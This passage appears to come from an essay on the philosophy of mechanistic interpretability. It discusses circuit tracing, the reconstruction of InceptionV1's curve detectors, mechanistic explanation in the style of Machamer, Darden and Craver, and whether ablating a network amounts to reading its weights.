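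Researchers who trace large networks also rely on slopes instead of exact effects. Zhang and Wang note that recent circuit tracing applies such estimates to learned features, and they treat activation patching as the gold standard for judging them. They propose a reliability score that compares the error from curvature with the estimate. In the earlier example of a², both were 4, so the score is 1, which means the estimate could be badly wrong. Researchers can compute this score for every component and correct only the estimates with high scores. Zhang and Wang leave open how much extra curvature the learned features introduce.

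### What a mechanistic account has to include

Philosophers who write about interpretability mostly think that reading the weights is one step among several. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, assigning these to parts, manipulating the parts, and trying to rebuild the system. Their example is a curve-detecting circuit that Chris Olah and his colleagues described in 2020 and 2021 in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five layers and about 50,000 weights.

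Olah's team claimed that the algorithm could be "read off the weights", but Kästner and Crook describe a longer process. The team first generated images that strongly activate each neuron and used them to sort the neurons into families. They then followed the weights from the curve detectors back to the input. To check that the neurons respond to curves in general, rather than just to a few curved objects, they showed the network artificial curves with different colours and fills. Finally, one of them set the weights of a new network by hand, following their account, and found that it responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

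Kästner and Crook regard this reconstruction as a severe test, one the account would probably have failed if it were false. It is a good test of whether the proposed algorithm can detect curves, but it is less clear that it shows InceptionV1 uses this algorithm. A network built by hand to use the clock algorithm would add numbers correctly, but that wouldn't show that the trained networks use the same algorithm. The curve detectors are a stronger case because the team copied the structure they had found in the weights and compared the responses of neurons, not only final answers.

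Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, argues that a network is a mechanism in the sense of Machamer, Darden and Craver, with entities and activities organised to produce something. Its entities include neurons, filters and circuits, its activities include filtering an image and passing on a signal, and its run has a beginning and an end. He assumes that neurons are mathematical abstractions of parts of the hardware. Patterns of activation can also count as parts if they represent features of the input, which he says interventions can often establish. So the weights supply candidate parts, but researchers usually need interventions to show which of them contribute to the computation.

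In a network's run, the rule for how each step's result depends on what came before completely describes that step. If anything more is going on, it is in the chip, and the same network would give the same answers on a different chip, apart from rounding. So Rabiza's view may not favour people who think that production is something over and above dependence, even though a run is an unbroken process from input to output.

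Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, set a stricter standard for weight reading than Rabiza does. They hold that internal structure explains something only once researchers have validated its role by observing its effects on the system's output. They also count behaviour as evidence about mechanisms. The pizza method, for example, predicts weaker scores when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, which anyone can check without examining the network's internals.

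"Observed" seems too strong for small networks, because Gross and colleagues proved effects on the output for sequences that nobody has run. For large networks the requirement is reasonable, since nobody can yet derive much from the weights. Williams and colleagues also reject the idea that a network has one true decomposition, and think researchers should judge a division into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention. That is a sensible response to the toy network with two circuits, but it doesn't help with the clock and the pizza, where the accounts disagreed about a factual question, whether the neurons' inputs lie on the rim of a circle or fill the disc.

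*Evaluating Explanations* gives a strict definition, on which an explanation must give a continuous, step-by-step causal chain. On its own, this definition would be too broad, because a printout of every multiplication in a run would qualify but explain nothing to anyone. Nanda, Yip and their colleagues were looking for a short, accurate description of what is in the printout.

Researchers still need that search when they have every weight, and in practice they conduct it with interventions, but the need is only practical. The result of removing part of a rat's brain depends on facts about the rat that nobody has written down. When a researcher ablates a component of a network, a computer calculates the result from the weights and the changed activation, and she could do the same arithmetic on paper given enough time. Ablating a network is therefore a way of reading its weights one input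 at a time, whereas a proof like those of Gross and colleagues covers all the inputs together.
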